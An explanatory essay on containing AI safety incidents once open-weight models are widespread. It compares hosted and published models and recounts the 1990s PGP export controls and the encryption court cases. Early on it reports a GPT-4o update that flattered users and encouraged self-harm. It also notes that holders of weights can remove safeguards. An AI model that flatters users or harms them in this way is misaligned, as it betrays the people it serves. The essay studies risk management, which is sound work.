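# Whether AI safety incidents can be contained once capable open-weight models are widespread

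## Containing an AI incident: hosted models and published weights

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI model causes or nearly causes serious harm, through misuse or its own behaviour. Containing an incident means keeping it from continuing or spreading, and how far anyone can do that depends on who holds the model. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it over the internet. If the model proves dangerous, they can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. Other developers publish the model as a file. Thousands of people may then have copies that work as well as the original, and no one can switch them all off.

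In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. When they wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from a single website.

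### Weights, training and release

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the network a huge collection of text, images or other data, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

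Running a model, called inference, means using its weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. For example, a clinic can adapt a general model to medical notes for far less than the original training cost. Distillation is a related technique in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, often into a smaller and cheaper model.

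A hosted model is one whose weights stay on the servers of the developer or its partners. Users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run, modify and pass on. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that this overstates their openness, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data or the full code. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

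Developers add safeguards to both hosted and open-weight models, either to make the model refuse harmful requests or to detect and block those requests. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

### The steps of incident response

Writers on AI have borrowed computer security's standard sequence for dealing with incidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used to draw it as a cycle of preparation, detection, analysis, containment, eradication, recovery and review. The current edition of its guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), keeps much the same tasks but rearranges them, because incidents have become frequent and recovery can now take months. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the sequence to AI models and limits its proposals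 to hosted ones. It describes the restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open models.

The first step in containing an incident is detecting it. The developer of a hosted model can log requests, run automated monitors over them and notice when an account repeatedly asks for attack code. When the weights are public, the requests can stay on the user's own machine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that developers can then no longer observe use or trace misuse back to its source. Their admission carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes the open-weight GLM models. They suggest relying on indirect signals instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems and technical monitoring of altered versions that people post in public, but in practice the victim will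 often be the first to notice.

A hosted developer can also use the same logs to see what the model did, for which account and in what order. Investigators of an open-weight incident have only the traces on the victim's systems, unless they get hold of the attacker's machine. They can, however, download the same model and test it for as long as they like without asking permission. Researchers are also working on watermarks and fingerprints that would show which model produced a text or which original model an altered one came from. Tse and colleagues concede that a determined person can defeat both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless includes tracing tools among its priorities, on the ground that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

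Containment is where the two cases differ most. O'Brien and colleagues list what a hosted developer can do, roughly in order of severity:

- block particular users or groups;
- limit how many outputs the model produces in an hour;
- filter outputs or take away features;
- forbid certain uses;
- shut the model down.

They illustrate the choice with an imaginary company whose customers turn its model into a swarm of semi-autonomous agents, some of which run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores an hourly limit on requests but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds other measures for providers, including isolating the servers that run a model and freezing the systems that fine-tune it. A provider can also withdraw a model completely, as the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable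 5 in June 2026 showed.

None of these measures affects a downloaded copy. Websites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete the file, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. It does little against someone who already has the file or knows where to find another copy. Some releases don't depend on a website. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Licence terms are even less effective. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.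 The remaining option is containment on the network under attack, where the victim can disconnect machines, close accounts and block traffic.

Removing the cause is also easier with a hosted model. Its developer can retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and every user gets the correction at once. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version too, but users must choose to adopt it, and those who liked the fault will keep the old one. However, the victim of an attack can usually remove a different cause by fixing the software flaw or changing the stolen password that let the attacker in. Fixing the flaw protects that system against the same attack by anyone, whatever model they use.

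Recovery differs least between hosted and open models. A company restores its files from an offline backup the same way whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open one or none. But shutting down a hosted model also hurts innocent customers, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to arrange alternatives for these customers in advance.

After an incident, the developer of a hosted model can apply what it learned to the model that caused the incident, while the developer of an open-weight model can apply it only to the next release. Others can use the lessons sooner if somebody reports the incident. Defenders can repair similar systems, and websites can look for similar files.

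### Three meanings of containment

Containing an AI incident can mean stopping the event, which ends a particular attack or malfunction; stopping the actor, which keeps the person or group responsible from trying again; or removing the capability, so that nobody can use the model in that way again. The developer of a hosted model can achieve all three for that model with one decision. With an open-weight model, achieving one may not achieve the others.

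Suppose a thief downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a rented server and uses it to break into a ferry company's booking system. The company's technicians notice strange logins, disconnect the system and restore it from a backup by morning, which stops the event. Two weeks later the police trace the payments for the server and arrest the thief, which stops the actor. Although nobody made a mistake, the capability is still available, because everyone who downloaded the weights still has them and another thief can use them to attack another ferry company the same day.

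Removing a released model would require a recall, which means ending all use of it. No method exists for doing this with published weights. Bengio and colleagues state that there is no way to roll back all existing copies.

Stopping actors is more promising, because running a large model takes hardware as well as the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight high-end graphics chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Most people who want that much hardware will rent it, and the rental company can refuse them. This makes rented hardware a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or service that can still be controlled after the weights are public. The chokepoint is less effective for small models. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, could already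 run on a personal computer in early 2025, according to the same paper.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Defenders can use part of this lag, called preparation time, to find and fix weaknesses, with the closed model's help if they have access to it. These fixes can leave fewer targets when the capability spreads, though they do not prevent it from spreading.

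### What open weights offer

Much of what makes an open model hard to contain also makes it useful to honest people, so the difficulty of containment is not reason enough for developers to withhold weights.

Privacy is the clearest benefit of open weights. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to an outside company. It chooses this setup because no outsider monitors its use, though this also makes incidents harder to investigate. Some research on how models work and how to make them safe requires access to the weights, and AISI says this is true of part of its own research. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model.

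Open-weight models can also save users money. Someone else has paid for the training, so users pay only for the computing, and a university or small firm can build on a model it could not have afforded to train, for example by adapting it to a language that large companies neglect. Among the models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025, DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from its open-weight model v3, while Anthropic charged $15 for the same amount from its closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both prices were for hosted access, and a buyer with idle hardware might have paid even less to run the open model.

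Open weights also make users independent of the provider. A provider can change a hosted model without notice or withdraw it, but it cannot recall a downloaded copy, so the copy's owner keeps the same model for as long as the hardware lasts. This independence is also useful in emergencies. Tse and colleagues observe that defenders can run open models on their own infrastructure during an incident without depending on a handful of companies.

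Bengio and colleagues judge that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. For more capable models, they describe a test of marginal risk, which measures how much danger a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. The test is reasonable for a single release, but they warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA used the same test in 2024 and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

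### Export controls and the encryption precedent

A government that wanted to restrict weights might use export controls, which require a licence before specified goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its rule *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so a transmission over the internet can count.

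An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country of nationality. The company must first get a licence for this "deemed export" if sending the technology to that country would require one. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. AI developers employ researchers from many countries, so a control on a model could apply inside their own offices.

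US export controls, however, have a large gap called the published exclusion, which exempts information already available to the public. A control on the weights themselves therefore has to take effect before publication. Afterwards, a government must rely on chokepoints such as chips and hosting.

The most commonly cited precedent is the 1990s dispute over American controls on encryption software, which keeps messages secret from anyone without the key. In that case too, the government tried to license software that anyone could copy at almost no cost, that both banks and criminals wanted, and that programmers abroad could write themselves.

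## PGP and the export of encryption code as printed books

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret number. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible value until one works. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work, so longer keys give better protection. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a large organisation could search in the 1990s.

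Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that gave strong encryption to anyone with a personal computer. Earlier ciphers required two people to agree on a secret key in advance. PGP used public-key cryptography, in which each user has two matching keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it, so strangers can correspond in secret. Because public-key encryption is slow, PGP used it only to send the key for a faster cipher, IDEA, which encrypted the message itself with a 128-bit key.

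### Why encryption needed an arms licence

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). By the 1990s, companies and private citizens wanted it too. The report's preface describes the problem this posed for the government, which gathered intelligence by reading other people's messages and would be able to read fewer of them if everyone used encryption.

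Senior intelligence officials did not expect export controls to prevent the worldwide spread of strong cryptography for ever. After talking to them, the National Research Council concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay that spread and to let the government watch and influence what companies made. Any American firm that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad had to approach the government first.

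The controls rested on the Arms Export Control Act, under which the State Department kept a list of weapons and military equipment called the Munitions List. The list included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". Americans could use any encryption they liked in the United States, and the Clinton administration ruled out seeking a law to restrict this, according to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary of its position.

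An exporter needed specific approval from the State Department to send a listed product abroad. The department could take as long as it wanted and refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and the exporter could not challenge the decision in court. A licence generally covered a particular foreign recipient and specified uses, and the exporter had to write these limits into the contract. This procedure suited a company selling cipher machines to a foreign ministry, but it was hard to apply to free software, which has no sales contract and whose author does not know who will receive it.

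Exporters could also ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling to move a product to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could get something equivalent elsewhere. The State Department generally agreed to move products with 40-bit keys, but usually only their object code, the finished program that a computer runs and that people cannot easily modify. The source code, the text that programmers write and edit, generally stayed on the Munitions List. PGP had much longer keys, and Zimmermann was giving away the source code.

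### The release of PGP and the customs investigation

Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP in the first half of 1991 because he feared that Congress would soon restrict encryption software. A Senate anti-crime bill contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. Zimmermann explains in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that he made PGP free so that it would circulate before the government could suppress it. The resolution failed soon after PGP's release.

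Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, says he sent the program to two friends in June 1991. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet service that political activists all over the world could reach. Kelly Goen uploaded it to many local bulletin boards around the United States and posted it to a newsgroup on Usenet, a network of discussion boards whose computers copied messages to one another. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann had thought it controlled where the posting went.

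Volunteers around the world adapted PGP to other kinds of computer and translated it, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released PGP 2.0 in about ten languages. By 1994, Zimmermann wrote, very little of his original code remained. Even if the US government had destroyed every American copy, people abroad would have had the source code and the skill to keep developing it.

The US Customs Service began looking into the case shortly after the release of PGP 2.0, and Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act. Charles Arthur reported in *The Independent* that the maximum penalty for unlicensed export was 51 months in prison. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, pointed out in correspondence that prosecutors would have to establish for the first time that posting something on the internet was an export. They would also have to connect Zimmermann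 with the posting, and he maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself.

Intent was another difficulty for the prosecution. According to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, Dubois said his client gave PGP to friends as a political statement and never intentionally exported it. Zimmermann (2021) later wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the investigation, because doing so would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. That wish is hard to reconcile with the "US only" label. He may have wanted both to see the program spread abroad and to obey the law, but no court ever heard the evidence.

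The investigation ended on 11 January 1996. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that William Keane, an assistant US attorney in San Jose, consulted the Justice Department before announcing that his office would not prosecute anyone for the 1991 posting. Keane gave no reasons, but he told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in McCullagh (1996), *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*).

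### Moving the code onto paper

While the investigation continued, Zimmermann tried another way to get PGP abroad. In 1995, MIT Press printed the program's entire source code as a book, *PGP Source Code and Internals*. Zimmermann openly explained that readers could scan the pages and use optical character recognition (OCR) software to convert the images into text a computer could use.

Zimmermann had asked the State Department to rule that the book could be exported legally. He thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The department had already cleared *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code. But it refused to clear the same code on disk, and the engineer Philip Karn sued.

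Without waiting for the ruling, MIT Press put the PGP book on sale and booksellers shipped it abroad. Hortmann, who taught mathematics at the University of Bremen in Germany, reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) that his students had scanned the book into about 150 megabytes of images and begun converting them to text. He expected to find most of the mistakes by semi-automatic editing and hoped the compiler would reveal the rest by rejecting lines that made no sense.

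Hortmann planned to keep every intermediate file as proof that his code came from the book and not from "an illegal ftp", meaning a download of code exported from the United States without a licence. He was still trying to find out whether German law would let him publish the result or might require him to destroy the book.

At the end of 1996, the US government moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. Section 734.3(b)(2) made explicit that a book or other printed material containing encryption source code was not itself subject to the regulations, although the same text on a disk or website still was. *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997), a licence from Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., the company Zimmermann had founded, cites this provision.

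The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, suggested a reason for this distinction in *Scanning the Source Code*, a chapter of its 1998 book about a cipher-breaking machine. It argued that officials expected to lose in court if they censored books, because judges understood books and might be less sure about floppy disks. The EFF was not neutral, because it was sponsoring the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the controls. But its account fits the wording of the regulations, in which the government reserved the option of controlling printed code later.

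The EFF could sell its book abroad but believed that emailing the code printed in it to a foreign colleague would be illegal. The Commerce Department had told Peter Junger, a law professor who was also suing, that an American web page could link to encryption software on foreign sites, so the EFF promised to link to any electronic copy of its book that appeared overseas.

### How volunteers turned the books back into software

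In 1997, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages and exported them to Europe. Scanning that much code is risky because one wrong character can stop a program from compiling or, worse, change what it does without anyone noticing. The company therefore printed each line with a checksum, a short code calculated from the line's characters.

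In a simplified checksum, each letter counts as its position in the alphabet, so "cat" has the checksum 3 + 1 + 20 = 24. If the OCR program misreads the word as "oat", the letters add up to 36, and the proofreader knows from the mismatch to look at that line again. PGP's tools used a more sensitive calculation and added a checksum for each page.

A reader abroad also needed a program to check the checksums, and that program was on paper too. The EFF, which used the company's tools for its own book, describes the solution:

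1. The reader scans a single page containing a short program, corrects it by hand and deletes the checksums from a working copy so that it will run.
2. The reader runs this program on the original scan of the same page. Whenever a line fails its checksum, the program opens a text editor so that the reader can correct the line. If all is well, it produces a clean copy of itself.
3. The reader uses the clean copy to check a second, slightly better program, which also tests the page checksums.
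4. The reader uses the second program to check the rest of the book.

Volunteers shared the checking for PGP 5.0. Green's *Re: New PGP signatures (fwd)* (June 1997) passed on a request for proofreaders outside the United States. Each would receive 100 pages and would need a computer with the right software, but no scanner. According to the international PGP project's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), more than 70 people from all over Europe put in a total of over 1,000 hours.

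They finished correcting the code in August at Hacking in Progress, an open-air festival in the Netherlands. The blogger behind Financial Cryptography recalls about 20 people at the busiest point, working in twos and threes on the last pages with errors and carrying the corrected files back to a tent. Someone uploaded the finished code at about 3 a.m. on Sunday, and only one person was still awake at 5 a.m. to compile it.

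In *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, a volunteer using the name Antonomasia (1997) recorded problems with scanning and proofreading the books. The checksums counted spaces, but wide printed tabs hid them, so the proofreader had to guess how many there were, and a line that looked perfect could still fail. The OCR software seemed to be designed for ordinary language and changed the code to resemble it, turning "*bn" into "*ten", for example. It also misread some of the checksums. About 30% of the proofreading was spent on programmers' comments, which do not affect how a program runs, and Antonomasia suggested leaving them out of future books.

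The company kept the comments but fixed many of the other problems before it printed PGP 5.5. New fonts made tabs and repeated spaces visible, and a new repair program corrected many scanning errors automatically. The company also published these tools as a book. Over Christmas 1997, Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University in the Netherlands and Ståle Schumacher, who worked on the international PGP site, scanned and corrected the new version by themselves.

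Camphausen (1998) published Nijssen's account of the work in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*. One computer did only scanning, at a little under 30 seconds a page, and on several days it ran from nine in the morning until eleven at night. Its sheet feeder held 50 pages, so somebody had to refill it roughly every half hour. The team scanned about 10,000 pages and threw away 3,000 of them because the first results were poor. The whole job, including correcting 5,000 pages of program code, took roughly 100 hours, or about 50 pages an hour, compared with about six for PGP 5.0.

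The hardest part of PGP 5.0 had been a compressed binary file, which contains no words or commands to help a proofreader spot errors. In PGP 5.5, the equivalent file filled 217 pages. Nijssen and Schumacher rescanned every page that had an error. After a few rounds, only six pages needed correcting by hand, and the file was ready within eight hours.

Camphausen had proofread part of PGP 5.0 and was surprised enough by the speed to ask whether the two men had received special help. Nijssen replied that they had not and would have refused it, because "this game should be played 'by the book'". The question mattered because users abroad had to trust the international site about where its code came from. If the company had secretly sent the files over the internet, the new version would have been no more legal than a smuggled copy.

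### What the controls achieved

The export controls did not keep PGP inside the United States. In his 1994 preface, Zimmermann already called it a worldwide de facto standard for encrypting email. People abroad therefore had PGP before the scanning project, which gave them a legally exported version. The project described PGP 5.0i, the international edition, as the first version that was completely legal to use outside the United States. Volunteers spent over 1,000 hours recreating files that the company could have sent them in minutes.

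Zimmermann believes the investigation helped PGP by making it famous. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the case did attract a lot of press coverage. He also reports a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA. Morris told him that when PGP appeared, the agency worried its source code would teach many people to write strong public-key software. If that was the main fear, export licences offered little protection, because PGP used algorithms from the open academic literature.

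The controls were better at delaying the spread of encryption than at preventing it, especially when applied to companies. A company that sells software has premises, customers and income to lose, so it usually applies for the licence. C2Net, an American firm, avoided the controls by having a team abroad write its encryption software. Its founder, Sameer Parekh, recalled that most other firms sold "broken products" to their overseas customers. Parekh competed with those firms and may have been biased, but the National Research Council also found that the licensing process had influenced which cryptography was available on the international market.

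The Financial Cryptography blogger goes further and argues that the government won strategically, because its interference left the internet with poor security for years. One reader, James Donald, disagreed and blamed encryption tools that were hard to use because they required people to understand what the software was doing. Both explanations are plausible, and PGP's history does not show how much each contributed.

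The delay for PGP itself was short and getting shorter. More than six weeks passed between Green's message and the upload of PGP 5.0 from the festival, but Nijssen and Schumacher needed only about two weeks for PGP 5.5. Foreign users who did not care about the law could have got the software even sooner if they found an unlicensed copy.

Printing would not work for a large AI model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which would fill 405 million pages at 1,000 weights to a page. Developers would not need to print them anyway, because the exclusion for published material also covers material that anyone can download. The encryption controls shaped the behaviour of identifiable companies that wanted to keep doing business in the United States but had little effect on free copies or on programmers abroad, and that difference does carry over to AI.

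The export controls also put American authors at personal risk. *Cyber Rebel* (Harrington, 1996) described the three-year investigation of Zimmermann as nerve-racking for him and his family. The 1995 book's list of contributors omits Hal Finney, an American who had worked on PGP 2.0. Zimmermann later added a note explaining that it had not been safe to name Finney because he lived where US prosecutors could easily reach him.

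Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. remained careful after the case closed, and had good reason to. Keane had brought no charges, so no judge had considered whether the 1991 posting was an export, and Americans who put encryption software online could still face the same kind of investigation. The company's 1997 licence covered only source code taken directly from printed material, and foreigners who sent in improvements had to declare that no employee had given them technical help.

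## Court rulings on encryption code and the free-speech status of model weights

Zimmermann's case never reached a judge, but three lawsuits against the encryption controls did. The engineer Philip Karn, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger all relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

The courts decided much less than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. The judge in Karn assumed for the sake of argument that code was speech and upheld the export control anyway. Bernstein won on appeal, but the court withdrew the opinion within five months. The judges in Junger held that the First Amendment protects source code, without deciding whether the export rules violated it. The narrowness of these rulings matters for AI because a control on weights has to take effect before publication,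 which is when American courts are most suspicious of government limits on speech.

### Prior restraint and levels of scrutiny

A prior restraint stops people from speaking or publishing, instead of penalising them afterwards. A law requiring an official to approve each issue of a newspaper before it goes to press is a prior restraint, whereas a libel suit after publication is not. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They particularly distrust licensing schemes that give officials broad discretion, because an official can suppress views he dislikes without admitting it, and authors who need his approval may censor themselves.

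In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for film censorship schemes. The licensing official must decide within a short, fixed time; a court must be able to review the decision promptly; and the government must go to court itself and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme needs the third safeguard.

Courts also vary how strictly they scrutinise a restriction on speech. If a city bans loudspeaker messages that criticise the mayor, the ban depends on the content of the speech, so a court applies strict scrutiny. The city must show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule, and it will usually lose. A ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral and faces only intermediate scrutiny. The city needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the ban must not restrict much more speech than that reason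 requires. Lawyers often call this the O'Brien test, after a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards although the defendant had burned his in protest.

A facial challenge attacks a rule itself, including its effect on other people. An as-applied challenge claims only that the government may not use the rule against the plaintiff's own activity. Bernstein and Junger both brought facial challenges, which judges allow less readily than as-applied ones.

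### Karn and the disk

In February 1994, Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The department cleared the book in less than three weeks but warned that its answer did not cover disks. Karn then asked about a disk containing the source code printed in the book. The department classified it as a "defense article", a category that also included tanks and body armour, and rejected two appeals. Karn sued in September 1995.

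In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the Munitions List. But the Act could not bar Karn's constitutional claims, so Richey had to consider those.

Karn argued that people could read the code on a screen and that the disk also held programmers' comments, which only humans use. Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered both so he could consider whether the government had justified the restriction. In a footnote, he declined to rule on source code without comments, describing such code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

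Karn also argued that the disk was "pure speech" and that any restriction on it therefore required strict scrutiny. Richey replied that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for a restriction, whatever form the speech takes. The government was restricting the disk because encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because it disapproved of any idea in the code. Richey therefore applied the O'Brien test and found that the control passed it.

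Karn's most practical argument was that the control was useless, because either foreigners could already get the algorithms from the book or the internet, or the algorithms were so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey refused to examine this argument because he thought it was for the president to judge the danger from spreading encryption. A judge who took the same view today could reject an AI developer's argument that requiring a licence for its weights is pointless when a comparable Chinese model is free to download.

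Richey also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn admitted that encrypting something with the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk. The volunteers who scanned the PGP books soon showed that this extra effort could be small.

The ruling left open whether code is speech and whether the government could have controlled the book. The case continued in 1997, when the D.C. Circuit sent it back to the lower court in *Karn v. Department of State* because the government had moved oversight of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. In *Good news in my crypto case*, Karn (1999) reported that a new judge had granted him a hearing and the right to demand evidence from the government. In January 2000, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available source code, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case. He wrote in *The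 Applied Cryptography Case* that this was less satisfying than winning but in practice gave him everything he wanted.

### Bernstein and the licensing rules

Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later wrote instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of these, though it exempted the paper after he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favour, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

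Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It could not encrypt anything because Bernstein had left out a necessary part called a hash function, which turns data into a fixed-length code from which nobody should be able to work out the original. The government controlled encryption software but not hash functions, and Bernstein designed Snuffle partly to show how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption software.

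In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that cryptographers write source code partly for one another, because it expresses a method more precisely than ordinary English and lets colleagues test it. She compared source code to a mathematician's equations. Bernstein had submitted many expert statements supporting this view, and the government had offered no evidence against them.

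The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or an instruction manual because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone translates it into object code. More importantly, she wrote, speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. She gave the example that computers would soon obey spoken commands, which would not entitle the government to require a license to speak.

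After deciding that the code was expressive, the panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the majority considered almost no limit. They had 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but not to a court. The rules therefore lacked at least two of the *Freedman* safeguards.

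Fletcher emphasised that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. The panel gave no opinion on object code and did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. It also did not consider a rare exception that allows prior restraints when publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, because the government had not relied on it. The opinion therefore did not rule out a licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and access to the courts.

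Judge Myron Bright joined the majority opinion but agreed with the dissenter, Judge Thomas Nelson, that source code also controls computers and in that respect has no First Amendment protection. Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it to encrypt their messages and have no interest in discussing it. He considered exporting the code closer to conduct than to speech and would have allowed Bernstein only an as-applied challenge.

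On 30 September 1999, the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999), withdrew the first opinion, so it binds no court. The larger panel never heard the case. Before it could, the government added what Bernstein, on his website cr.yp.to, calls "a big exception" to its rules. The Ninth Circuit then sent the case back to Patel in April 2000, according to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016).

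Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel that officials would not enforce several of them. For example, researchers working together at a conference would not have to email the government every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (cr.yp.to, 2003), quotes Patel as saying that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

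### Junger and the protection of source code

Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to its export controls. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy of the book would need a licence if it contained controlled software. Junger never applied for a licence and challenged the rules themselves.

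Junger lost in the district court, where Judge James Gwin held that the function of encryption code outweighed its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He called source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming" and held that the First Amendment protects it. He wrote that courts should consider what the code does only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

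Martin did not do that weighing. He explained that under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it. He also accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not resolve whether it did here. Because the government had changed its rules after oral argument, he sent the case back to the district court to decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new ones. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) write in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the court applied intermediate scrutiny to the rules, but the court only described the test.

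Martin's description of the test would help an AI developer more than Richey's approach. If the government has to show that a licence will reduce a real harm, a judge may well ask whether people can already download an equally capable model, and the capability lag would then become evidence. The government could more easily defend a control that gives hospitals and banks six months to repair their software than a control on a model when an equally capable one is already in circulation.

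### What "code is speech" leaves out

Unlike the Bernstein opinion, *Junger* remained in force. In the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, Junger's lawyer Raymond Vasvari compared the new protection for programming languages to the protection of music and poetry. Later cases show that the government can still restrict software, although the slogan "code is speech" suggests that it cannot.

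In 2001, the Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that the First Amendment covered the source code of a program for unlocking DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the code did. Atkinson and colleagues describe a similar result in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), another case about a copyright law. The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but still won under intermediate scrutiny. Both courts examined the restrictions more closely because the code counted as speech, but neither struck them down.

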